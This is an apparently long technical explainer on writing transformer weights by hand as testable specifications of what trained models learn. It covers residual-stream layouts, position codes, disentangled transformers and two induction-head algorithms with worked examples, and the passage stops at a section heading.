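# Writing a transformer by hand to test what a trained one has learned

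## What it means to write a transformer by hand and test it

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and computes an output at each position. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network. Training sets them by gradient descent, which adjusts them a little at a time to lower an error score called the loss. Because nobody chooses the individual weights, training a network doesn't explain how it does its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this, usually by looking for structure in the trained weights. Alternatively, a person can write down weights that would carry out a known algorithm, then check whether a trained transformer does the same thing. An algorithm written as transformer weights and offered as a hypothesis about a trained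 model is called a specification.

### The parts of a transformer

The input arrives as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. The vector for "cat" is the same wherever "cat" appears, so the model also needs a position code, a vector that represents the token's place in the sequence. Many models add the two vectors. This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each position, which every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any layer, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

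Layers only add to the residual stream, so a result stays there until a later layer writes its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can keep results separate by writing them along different directions. A buffer is a set of directions that holds one intermediate result.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head has to settle where to look and what to bring back, and Elhage and colleagues show that these are separate computations. For the first, the head computes a score for position i looking at position j:

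score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

Here x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and the matrix in brackets is the query-key product. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives attention weights A_ij that are positive and sum to one. In a language model that predicts the next token, a causal mask removes every score for a later position, so that the head cannot look ahead. What the head adds to the stream at position i is

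Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

where W_O W_V is the value-output product. It determines which part of x_j the head copies and along which directions it writes the copy.

A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, adds a constant, replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Most real transformers also rescale the vector before each layer, a step that hand analyses often leave out.

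The smallest transformer has no layers. It is W_U W_E, so it can guess the next token only from the present one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best it can do is approximate the logarithm of how often each token follows each other token. This is a simple specification of what the product of the trained matrices should contain.

The hand-written transformer predicts the product of W_Q and W_K rather than each matrix, because many different pairs have the same product and behave identically. The residual stream also has no preferred axes, so if you rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, the outputs stay the same. Two transformers can therefore run the same algorithm with no weights in common.

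### From an algorithm to weights to a test

In this method, a researcher chooses an algorithm known to solve the task, writes it as transformer weights, and tests a trained model against it. Most of the detail is in the second step, where the researcher must specify how the vectors encode tokens and positions, which buffer holds each result, and what each head and feed-forward layer does in the algorithm.

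MadHatter (2021), in *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a small example that separates "She saw a red apple" from the doubtful "She saw a red", because an adjective needs something to modify. Each grammatical property gets its own direction, so the vector for "red" is 1 along "adjective", 1 along "red" and 0 elsewhere. The query-key product of one head gives a score of 1 when an adjective attends to a noun. Most other words get a score of 2 for attending to the markers that open and close the sentence, which have nothing to copy, to keep the head from changing them. The value-output product turns "noun" into a new property, "licensed". So "red" attends to "apple" and has "licensed" added to its vector, and a later layer can reject any sentence with an unlicensed adjective.

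Softmax always spreads some attention across every word, so MadHatter multiplies the scores by a large number to put nearly all of it on one. A standard transformer instead divides the scores by the square root of the key size. If "apple" scores 1 and the other six words score 0, a multiplier of 10 gives "apple" more than 99.9 per cent of the attention. The head would fail under a causal mask because it needs to attend to later words.

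Weights written out in full can also be checked in full, and checking this head shows that the post's worked figures leave out its positional term, which favours the next token. In the shorter sentence, "red" has no noun to attend to, so without that term all its scores are zero and softmax would spread its attention evenly over the six tokens. Two of them, "saw" and "red" itself, also yield "licensed", so "red" would receive a third of the signal, whereas the post's figures give none. The example comes out right only when the positional term directs attention to the next token, which here is the closing marker.

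The feed-forward layers compute logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a or b", and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b". A commenter on the post suggested this as a tidier version of MadHatter's own.

The last step needs a trained model and a stated level of match, which can be agreement in outputs, internal states, causal effects or weights. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) applies a demanding test to the weights. It averages the query-key and value-output products of a hand-derived algorithm equally with those of a trained transformer, and reports the loss of the averaged model over the course of training. If the two solved the task in unrelated ways, the averaged model would probably perform poorly. The test is not fully independent, because the algorithm's free parameters come from the trained weights.

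Ordinary reverse engineering works in the opposite direction, from the trained model to an algorithm. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah compares a trained network to a compiled binary, except that nobody ever wrote source code for it. The reverse engineer tries to recover source code from the binary. Someone with a specification writes the source code first and then checks whether the binary matches it. This gives a definite prediction for each head and buffer, which tests on the trained model can refute, but the method can only confirm algorithms that somebody has thought of.

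In practice the two approaches mix. Small transformers that learn addition modulo a fixed number do it with a "clock" algorithm that represents numbers as rotations. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) notes that the earlier work which established this had to hypothesise the mechanism in advance, design probes for it and verify the circuits by hand. The paper's own automated method, ACE, does not require a prior hypothesis about the form of the computation. A researcher can fix more or less of the mechanism before looking at the trained weights, and a full specification fixes nearly all of it.

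### Three uses of hand-written weights

People write weights by hand to answer different questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

One question is whether an architecture can do a task at all. A set of weights that does the task, called a construction, is enough to show that it can, even if no trained model uses those weights. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) places much of the earlier literature in this category, including compilers that turn programs into weights, because such work fixes the architecture and studies what can be written into it. A construction doesn't show what an architecture cannot do. MadHatter concedes in a comment that hand-coding gives only a lower bound on what a component can do, since gradient descent may find uses for it that no person would.

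A construction becomes a specification when someone claims that a trained model works the same way. This claim is empirical. Hand-written weights that solve the task are weak evidence for it, because many algorithms can give the same answers, and a proof that transformers can run an algorithm does not show that any trained transformer runs it.

Researchers can also use hand-written weights to test interpretability tools. Whoever wrote the network knows how it works, so they can check a tool's report against a known answer, which trained models usually lack. The 2023 paper on the compiler Tracr mentions this use in its subtitle, "Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability". *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), which cites the Tracr paper, has an AI agent write new capabilities into a language model's weights. A tool that works on hand-written weights may still fail on a trained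 model, because people tend to give each property its own direction, whereas trained networks often pack several unrelated features into the same neurons.

### Curve detectors written by hand

The idea of testing an explanation by rewriting the network comes from OpenAI's work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that slides small grids of weights across the picture and has no attention heads. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that some of its neurons detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then studied ten of these neurons in a single layer in *Curve Detectors*. Each responds most strongly to curves at its own orientation and less as the curve turns away, and together the ten cover the full circle of orientations.

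*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. One is that the algorithm can be read from the weights. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, at the points along the arc where their orientation fits, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues admit that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, so the part they can read may not be the part that matters.

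The seventh argument addresses that doubt with the equivalent of a clean-room reimplementation, which in software is a program rewritten from a description of what the original does, without copying its code. Olah reimplemented the curve circuit with a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 parameters in all. The slides of a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, present this as one way researchers can check that they are not fooling themselves.

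Cammarata expanded the artificial network for publication. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues showed synthetic curves to the hand-written and natural neurons and compared the responses. The hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but differed in how they handle colour and texture. The natural detectors respond to a curve largely regardless of its colour, brightness or surface, and the hand-written ones lacked that robustness. The explanation had therefore captured how the network detects a curve's shape, but not how it largely ignores these other properties.

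Olah also replaced InceptionV1's curve detectors with hand-written neurons. According to a commenter under *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, who cites a footnote by Olah's team, this recovered about 60 per cent of the accuracy that the network loses when the curve detectors are removed. This is a harder test than comparing responses to drawn curves, because the later layers have to be able to use the new neurons' outputs. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah calls the ability to hand-write the weights "a very high standard" for understanding a system. He adds that the largest circuit anyone had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions.

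Olah had studied the trained weights for a long time before writing any by hand, so the exercise tested an explanation that reverse engineering had already produced. A specification taken from a textbook algorithm doesn't draw on the trained weights, so it is more likely to be wrong. But if the trained model does match it, the match is harder to attribute to hindsight.

### Hard-coded transformers and a warning

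MadHatter wrote transformers by hand in 2021 as a spare-time project, setting all the weights by inspection, without gradient descent. The first post, *Teaser*, reports English-to-French translation on a toy corpus of about 150 sentences and a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical, on a corpus of a couple of hundred. It also reports sentiment analysis, but the network shown for that task in the second post is recurrent, not a transformer. The code for the grammaticality classifier was 1,800 lines long.

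MadHatter acknowledged that the scores mean little, because once the programmer has looked at a sentence and patched the rules to handle it, that sentence is in effect training data. Another commenter objected that language processing researchers had tried hand-made rules for decades and found them insufficient without learning from data. MadHatter replied with some untested ways to combine the two, such as starting from a strong trained transformer and gradually replacing parts of it with legible rules. The long-term goal was to match the performance of a trained transformer of similar size, but that would not show whether the two networks worked alike.

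A commenter under *Teaser* had run into this problem after hand-coding a neural network for a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares to earn reward. The hand-coded network chose the best move everywhere, but gradient descent later learned a very different algorithm for the same game. Part of the reason was the Q-values, the network's estimates of how much reward each move will lead to. The commenter had only required the best move to have the highest Q-value, and often left the values of different moves very close together. The trained network pushed them further apart because a wider gap lowered the loss, even where it didn't change the choice of move.

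The same pressure acts on language models. Their usual loss keeps falling as the correct token's score rises further above the others, long after the model's top answer is right. A person who writes weights until the answers are correct is solving an easier problem than training does, and has no reason to arrive at the same solution. The commenter suggested that anyone who wants to know what gradient descent would learn should spend some time checking whether the trained network uses an algorithm similar to the handwritten one.

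## Storing tokens, positions and intermediate results in one vector

Before comparing a handwritten algorithm with a trained network, we have to decide where the handwritten one keeps its data. A transformer doesn't have named variables as an ordinary program does. It has only the residual stream, a vector at each position, so the first half of a specification is a layout showing what each part of that vector holds.

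### Blocks and buffers

Suppose a transformer has to output the previous token at each position, with a vocabulary of four tokens (a, b, c and d) and at most eight positions. A vector of twenty coordinates is enough for each position. The first four coordinates are the content block, with a 1 for the token at this position. The next eight are the position block, with a 1 for the token's place in the sequence. The next four are a buffer for the previous token, and the last four are the output block, the only part that the unembedding matrix reads.

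For the sequence a, d, b, the embedding at position 3 has a 1 for "b", a 1 for "third" and zeros everywhere else. One head attends to the previous position and copies that position's content block into the buffer, which becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), for "d". A second layer copies the buffer into the output block. In a task this small, the buffer could serve as the output, but a longer algorithm needs intermediate results that the unembedding matrix ignores.

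The blocks appear in the weights only as a pattern of zeros. The first head's query-key product is zero except where it compares one position block with another. Its value-output product is zero except where the columns for the content block, which the head reads, meet the rows for the buffer, which it writes to.

The layout of the vector depends on the task. *AlgoFormer* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that learns a regression from example inputs and labels in its prompt. An input token has its numbers in one block and zeros in a second, a label token has the reverse, and both have a position code underneath. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) builds a transformer that simulates a computer with w-bit memory cells, and the width of its stream only needs to be proportional to w. One vector doesn't have to hold the whole memory, because the model writes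 each change as new tokens and looks them up later.

### Writing to a block that is already in use

Layers add to the stream, so a head that writes to an occupied block adds to its contents instead of replacing them. If a second head copies "a" from position 1 into the buffer that already holds "d", the buffer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and later layers can't recover which token came from which head. This collision is detectable because a valid buffer contains a single 1. Collisions are harder to detect in a buffer that stores positions as plain numbers. Adding 3 to a stored 2 gives 5, which is also a valid position, so the next head retrieves the wrong token.

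The easiest way to avoid this is never to reuse a block. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of techniques for writing algorithms into transformer weights, describes this as the usual practice when width doesn't matter. Each layer writes only to coordinates that are still zero, so the transformer resembles a program without loops or branches that assigns each variable once and can read it on any later line.

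If width does matter, the specification has to clear the block before writing a new value there. A feed-forward layer can do this with two hidden units per coordinate, because −ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) equals −z for any number z, and adding −z to z leaves zero. An attention head can also clear a block by attending only to its own position and writing the negative of what it reads. All the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes, so one head can remove the old value while another adds the new one.

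Some constructions must reuse space in the vector. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) hard-codes weights that simulate programs and runs the same layers repeatedly. Because the weights are fixed, the layers can't use a new block on each pass, so they must clear any buffer they reuse before writing the next result to it.

Trained models may do something similar. Elhage and colleagues found some feed-forward neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. They take this as a hint of "memory management", and note that these neurons and heads might delete information only under certain conditions.

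### Codes for positions

A head often has to find one position among many. If the query holds the target position's code and each key holds its own position's code, the score is the inner product of the two codes. The lookup works if the target position scores higher than every other position. The gap is the difference between its score and the next highest.

A one-hot code gives every position its own coordinate, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. A sine and cosine pair places the positions around a circle, giving position i the code (cos iθ, sin iθ), and the inner product of two codes is the cosine of the angle between them. A nearly orthogonal random code sets each of m coordinates to +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. Two such codes agree in about half their coordinates, so the positive and negative terms of their inner product nearly cancel. If two codes with 16 coordinates agree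 in nine places and differ in seven, their inner product is (9 − 7)/16, or 0.125.

The table gives the inner products for eight positions. The single pair advances 45 degrees per position. The double pair adds a second circle that turns three times as fast and scales both circles down so that each code still has length 1.

| Code | Coordinates | Same position | 1 apart | 2 apart | 3 apart | 4 apart |
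|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One sine and cosine pair | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Two pairs | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Random signs | 16 | 1 | between −0.25 and 0.25 for 79% of pairs | same | same | same |

Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest score, so any gap above zero is enough. Softmax needs a multiplier to sharpen the scores. Yang and colleagues show that if each of at most N positions stores a 0 or a 1, multiplying the scores by log(8N) divided by the gap brings the retrieved value within a quarter of the right one. That is close enough for a feed-forward layer to round it. The multiplier is about 4 for the one-hot code in the table and about 14 for the single pair. At 1,000 positions, the one-hot code needs a multiplier of 9, while a single pair spread around the full circle has a gap of only 0.00002 and needs one of about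 455,000. Practical sinusoidal codes avoid this by using many pairs that turn at different speeds, as the original transformer did.

Sine and cosine pairs make it easy to shift by a fixed offset. Moving k places along the sequence is a rotation by k steps:

R(kθ) p(i) = p(i + k)

Here p(i) is the code of position i and R(kθ) is the two-by-two matrix that rotates by the angle kθ. If the query-key product contains this matrix with k = −1, every position attends to its predecessor, and the same four numbers work for every position. One-hot codes can also express the shift, using a matrix with ones just beside the diagonal, but this matrix needs a separate entry for each position. Learning the entry for position 10 would not help a model learn the one for position 500. Random codes have the same drawback, and each stored pair of neighbours also adds a little noise to the others.

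Random codes save space in long sequences. Yang and colleagues give a width that is enough to keep all the inner products between different positions below a chosen limit ε, with a failure probability of at most 1/N:

m = (12/ε²) log(2N), rounded up

With ε = 1/4, the formula gives 2,786 coordinates for a million positions, while a one-hot code needs a million. For 1,000 positions, the formula gives 1,460, which is more than the 1,000 a one-hot code needs. The two methods use the same number of coordinates at about 1,540 positions. The formula's number is guaranteed to be enough, but a lucky or well-chosen set of vectors can use fewer coordinates.

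A code can also save width by using larger or more precise numbers. If the stream holds j and j², a query for position q can compute the score 2qj − j², which is highest at j = q. For q = 3, positions 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The highest score is 1 above the next highest at any length, and the code takes only two coordinates, but the j² coordinate reaches a million at position 1,000. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) state in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that the width times the number of bits per coordinate has to grow at least as fast as log N to tell N positions apart.

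### The disentangled transformer

A specification with separate blocks is easy to read, but a standard transformer doesn't have to keep its blocks separate. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, point out that the outputs of different layers can overlap once the model adds them together, which makes it hard to tell what each direction holds. They formalised an alternative from earlier work by Friedman and colleagues, the disentangled transformer, whose architecture keeps the outputs separate by appending each head's output to the stream as a new block.

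Write h for the stream, with one row per position, and let attn(h; A) = softmax(mask(h A hᵀ)) h, where A is the query-key product. A standard layer without a feed-forward part computes

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + Σᵢ attn(h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾; Aᵢ) Vᵢᵀ

where Vᵢ is the value-output product of head i. A disentangled layer with m heads computes

h⁽ˡ⁾ = [h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, attn(h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾; A₁), …, attn(h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾; Aₘ)]

The brackets mean the blocks are concatenated. The stream starts as a one-hot token next to a one-hot position. Each head copies everything it attends to, so it needs no value-output product, and the output matrix at the end selects the relevant parts.

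Nichani and colleagues prove that standard and disentangled transformers are equally expressive if they are made only of attention layers. A disentangled transformer can imitate a standard one because, at each layer, the standard stream equals the disentangled stream times a fixed matrix B. At the start, B stacks the token and position embeddings. If a standard head has query-key product A, the disentangled head uses B A Bᵀ and gets the same attention weights. The new standard stream is again a fixed linear function of the longer disentangled one, so the same construction works at the next layer. A wide enough standard transformer can imitate a disentangled one by reserving empty coordinates for each head and copying the head's output into them.

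The equivalence therefore allows the widths to differ, and they differ a great deal. A layer with m heads multiplies the width by 1 + m. With 10 tokens, 20 positions and one head per layer, the stream grows from 30 coordinates to 60 after the first layer and 120 after the second, and would reach 122,880 after twelve. With eight heads per layer, it would reach 2,430 after two layers.

In small models, a fixed layout makes the trained weights readable. Nichani and colleagues trained a two-layer model of this size on sequences in which each token depends on an earlier one, according to a hidden pattern. In the first query-key product, which has 900 entries, only the block that compares positions with positions grew, and it converged to the hidden pattern. In the second, which has 3,600 entries, only a 10-by-10 block grew, which compares a position's own token with the token that the first head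 had copied. The next section works through an algorithm of this kind with its weights. The readable weights are little evidence of how a standard transformer stores its data, though, because the architecture fixed the layout before training.

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) uses disentangled transformers in a proof about reordering a shuffled sequence. It explains that standard transformers store information in orthogonal subspaces of the stream, while disentangled transformers store it in separate blocks. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes this out for two heads in successive layers of a standard model. After both heads, the stream is a sum of four token codes and four position codes, and the heads' value-output products have moved the copied codes into other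 subspaces. A disentangled stream after two such layers holds exactly these eight codes, each in its own block. In a standard model all eight share the original width, so a later head can pick one out cleanly only if the subspaces don't overlap.

### A layout with two copies of the same data

Some layouts don't give each result its own block. In *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) store the same data twice and use one copy as a moving buffer. A weighted automaton has n states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol has an n-by-n transition matrix, and the automaton multiplies these matrices as it reads. To simulate it, the transformer has to compute the product of all the matrices up to each position.

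The vector at position t holds the transition map of its symbol, written out as n² numbers, then a second copy of the same map, then a position code:

x_t = (map, map, cos(πt/T), sin(πt/T))

The vector has width 2n² + 2. In layer l, one head leaves the right-hand copy where it is. Another replaces the left-hand copy with the one from 2^(l−1) places back, which it finds by rotating the position code. The feed-forward layer multiplies the left matrix by the right one and writes the product into both halves so that the next layer can repeat the shift. Each product covers twice as many symbols as the last, so log₂ T layers are enough for a string of length T.

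A two-state automaton that counts zeros illustrates the steps. The map for the symbol 0 adds one to the count, and the map for 1 is the identity matrix, which leaves it unchanged. Multiplying two maps adds their counts. For the string 0100, the four positions start with counts of 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first layer combines each position with its neighbour on the left, which gives 1, 1, 1 and 2. The second layer combines each of these results with the one two places back, which gives 1, 1, 2 and 3, the correct running count of zeros. The computation takes ten coordinates and two layers.

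The first positions have nothing to their left, so the construction puts T padding tokens there, each holding the identity matrix. With T = 4 there are eight positions spaced 45 degrees apart, the same code as the single pair in the table. Because the positions form a full circle, the padding token at the far left reads from the last real symbol and picks up a stray matrix. This doesn't affect the real symbols, because none of them reads from the affected padding.

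The layout stays this small because the construction has no residual connections. Each layer replaces the vector, so the old maps don't need to be cleared, and the proof assumes that every layer receives the position code anew. The exact version also uses hard attention and a special feed-forward layer that can multiply two stored numbers. Rizvi and colleagues prove an approximate version for softmax and an ordinary feed-forward layer. That layer needs up to 2n⁴ + 3n² + 1 hidden units, or 45 for the counting automaton.

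They also trained transformers to simulate ten automata on strings of length 64, for which the construction uses six layers. Six reached the target error with at most ten layers. Two of these needed only two layers, two needed six and two needed eight. The two-layer models can't be following the construction, which has covered only four symbols after two layers. For the others, the experiment compared outputs and didn't examine how the models stored anything. In a separate test, the embedding sizes at which the error levelled off didn't closely follow the predicted n².

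### What a standard model adds

A standard model has far more results to store than its residual stream has dimensions, so many of them have to share directions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also found that token embeddings occupy a fairly small part of the stream, which leaves most of it free for other layers. A trained model may therefore have something like a content block, but its buffers are likely to overlap.

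Some recent architectures move closer to the disentangled form for practical reasons. According to *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), a feature from an early layer of a standard model remains in the sum much later, but the model can no longer read that layer's output selectively. Attention residuals, a 2025 design that the paper extends, keep each layer's output as a separate vector and let later layers select a weighted combination. The number of stored vectors grows with depth, but their width stays the same.

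Layer normalisation makes blocks depend on one another even when they don't overlap. The original form subtracts the mean of all the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. If the stream is (1, −1, 0, 0), the next layer receives 1.41 as the first coordinate under either form. If another layer then writes 3 and −3 into the last two coordinates, the first becomes 0.45 after normalisation, although its value in the stream hasn't changed. This can cause attention errors, because a position with a fuller stream has a weaker key and may receive less attention than one that matches the query less well.

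Yang and colleagues partly fix this by storing each value together with its negative, as in this example. This doubles the width, but it keeps the mean at zero, so even the original form of normalisation can only rescale the vector. Rescaling still makes it hard to clear a buffer, because a layer reads the rescaled value, and adding the negative of that value doesn't cancel the stored one. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) works around this with two layers and a code that survives normalisation. The first layer writes the number in coded form to blank coordinates. The second can read the code and also recompute the number itself, because the inputs are still in the stream.

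A specification usually fixes its token and position codes, but a standard model learns its token embeddings and often its position codes too. The learned vectors need not line up with any coordinate or be orthogonal to one another, so a researcher has to find the directions that correspond to a block before testing what it holds. Some models have no position block. For example, the softmax transformers that Brösamle trains for comparison use rotary codes, which rotate the queries and keys inside each head according to position and add nothing to the stream. A specification for such a model has to put the offset into the attention step.

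## Two hand-written transformers that find what followed a token

Given the sequence start, A, B, C, A, the task is to predict B, because B followed the previous A. "Start" is a special token that opens every sequence. The same rule lets a language model complete a surname whose only previous appearance was earlier in the same text. Elhage and colleagues call an attention head that applies this rule an induction head, and researchers have since found such heads in many trained language models. At least two algorithms produce this behaviour, and they store different information in the residual stream.

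Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For the token at position i, the task is to find the rightmost earlier position that holds the same token and output the token just after it. If the token hasn't appeared before, the output is a symbol that means "nothing".

One layer is rarely enough for this task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A share no information at first, so a head at the second A cannot pick out B as the right token. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if the product of its number of heads, width and bits per number grows at least in proportion to the input length.

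Their proof uses two people, Alice and Bob. Alice holds k bits, Bob wants one of them, and only Alice may send a message. They build a sequence in which Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. Another question mark ends the sequence, so the correct output there is the bit Bob wants. A single attention layer computes this output from a weighted average over all positions, and Alice can send her share of the average without knowing which bit Bob wants. If the transformer were small, her message would be shorter than k bits but would let Bob recover any of the k bits, which is impossible. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and the bits per number need to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

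### Copying the previous token

In the first algorithm, called the previous-token specification, every position stores the token that came before it. When a token A appears a second time, it attends to a position whose stored token is A.

The vocabulary has five tokens (start, A, B, C and an unused D), and there are five positions. All codes are one-hot. The residual stream has four blocks of five coordinates each: the token, the position, a buffer for the previous token, and the output. Each layer has one head and no feed-forward layer. The four matrices have 1,600 entries in total, of which only 19 are nonzero.

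| Matrix | Non-zero entries | Value | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, query-key | Position t in the query with position t − 1 in the key | 10 | 4 |
| Layer 1, value-output | Reads token v, writes it as previous token v | 1 | 5 |
| Layer 2, query-key | Token v in the query with previous token v in the key | 10 | 5 |
| Layer 2, value-output | Reads token v, writes it as output v | 1 | 5 |

The layer-1 head gives a score of 10 to the position just before its own and 0 to every other position. If softmax puts practically all the weight on the highest score, the stream holds this after layer 1:

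| Position | Token | Previous-token buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start |
| 2 | A | start |
| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | C | B |
| 5 | A | C |

In layer 2, the query at position 5 contains the current token, A. Only position 3 has A in its buffer, so it scores 10 and the others score 0. The head copies B, the token at position 3, into the output block at position 5.

If the unembedding matrix copied the 1 for B unchanged, the final softmax would give B a probability of 0.40, because the other four tokens would each have a score of 0. Multiplying the 1 by 10 raises the probability to 0.9998.

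Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write down the same algorithm for vectors that overlap slightly. In the notation of the worked example, their two query-key products are

Σ_t p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ and Σ_v e_v r_vᵀ

where p_t is the code of position t, e_v is the embedding of token v, and r_v is the vector that the first head writes when it copies v. Each term stores one pair of vectors that should score highly together. The codes are random, and the first head's value-output product is a random matrix that moves each token's vector to a nearly orthogonal direction, so r_v works as a buffer although nobody has reserved coordinates for it. Bietti and colleagues also add a feed-forward layer that stores how often each token follows each other token in general. Its output and the head's output add up, and their weights leave open which should prevail when the two disagree.

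### Why the sequence needs a start token

Without the start token, the sequence is A, B, C, A. The causal mask lets position 1 attend only to itself. A softmax over a single score is always 1, so position 1 copies its own token and stores A as its "previous" token. Position 2, which holds B, also stores A, correctly. When the query from position 4 is compared with the buffers, both of these positions match A with a score of 10, so the output is half A and half B.

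With the start token in place, position 1 stores "start". No later token is "start", so no later query matches it. Five extra entries in layer 2 could also remove the false match by subtracting 10 from every score for position 1. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) has a start token and also assumes a stricter mask in its previous-token layer, where each position can attend only to earlier ones and so can't copy itself.

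The start token is also useful when a token has no earlier occurrence. C at position 4 matches nothing, so its four scores are all 0 and the head writes an even mixture of start, A, B and C. According to Elhage and colleagues, induction heads in their trained models attend to the start token in this case and do nothing. To reproduce that, layer 2 can give the start token a score of 5 from every query, and its value-output product can leave out the entry for "start". C then puts 0.98 of its attention on a position with nothing to copy. This barely affects real matches, which still score 5 higher than the start token, so the second A still puts 0.993 of its attention on B. Some models build this into softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes an "additive sink", a learned constant in the denominator that absorbs most of the weight when no score is high.

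### Passing a position instead of a token

The second algorithm works more like a pointer in a computer program. At the second A, layer 1 finds the first A and records its position, 2. Layer 2 adds one and reads the token at position 3. The third block in this pointer specification is a positional buffer. The token, position and output blocks are unchanged, so the stream still has 20 coordinates. The specification has 24 nonzero weights.

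| Matrix | Non-zero entries | Value | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, query-key | Token v in the query with token v in the key | 10 | 5 |
| Layer 1, query-key | Position t in the query with position t in the key | −10 | 5 |
| Layer 1, value-output | Reads position t, writes it as pointer t | 1 | 5 |
| Layer 2, query-key | Pointer t in the query with position t + 1 in the key | 10 | 4 |
| Layer 2, value-output | Reads token v, writes it as output v | 1 | 5 |

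At position 5, the first A scores 10. The second A also matches itself, but the penalty of −10 reduces its score to 0, so the head copies the code for position 2 into the positional buffer. In layer 2, the entry that pairs pointer 2 with position 3 gives position 3 a score of 10, and the head copies B into the output.

With one-hot codes, the transformer gets this example right even without the penalty. The pointer would be half position 2 and half position 5. The shift turns these into positions 3 and 6, and position 6 doesn't exist. Position 3 still has the highest score, but that score is 5 instead of 10, so it receives 0.97 of the attention. With other codes, the penalty is essential. Suppose the position code is a single sine and cosine pair that turns 45 degrees per position. The average of the codes for positions 3 and 6 then points halfway between positions 4 and 5, so the head reads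 C and A instead of B.

This specification can avoid a false match without the start token. In A, B, C, A, layer 1 matches the last A to the A at position 1, and layer 2 reads B at position 2. Tokens without an earlier occurrence are harder to handle. If layer 1 attended to the start token by default, it would produce a pointer to position 1, and layer 2 would then copy the token at position 2. Layer 1 must therefore write nothing when it finds no match, and layer 2 needs its own default position to attend to.

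In a set of exercises on the website Transformer Circuits, written to accompany the paper by Elhage and colleagues, readers write the weights for both algorithms. The pointer version uses sine and cosine position codes and rotates the pointer to move it forward. The exercises introduce the previous-token version for models with rotary position codes, where the residual stream holds no position for a value-output product to copy.

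*Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of both versions, explains the difference in terms of composition, where a later head uses what an earlier head wrote. The first head's output goes into the second head's keys in the previous-token version and into its queries in the pointer version. The walkthrough reports that the pointer version seems to form less easily in training, and attributes much of this to architecture. The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed also kept positions out of the stream, so their lack of pointers is no evidence about models that can copy a position.

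A transformer without a position code might work out positions itself. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* constructs one with three layers, in which the first layer works out each position and the other two run the previous-token algorithm. *Induction heads* says its author knew of no trained model that rebuilds positions to use as pointers.

One transformer can also use both algorithms. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), an earlier paper by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, constructs a transformer that does repeated lookups. In the string baebcabebdea, the final a leads back to the b that followed the previous a, and that b leads back to the c that followed the b before it. The first two layers store previous tokens and match them, but layer 2 stores the position it found as well as the token. Each later layer follows these stored positions,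 doubling the number of lookups the transformer can chain.

### How much attention reaches the right position

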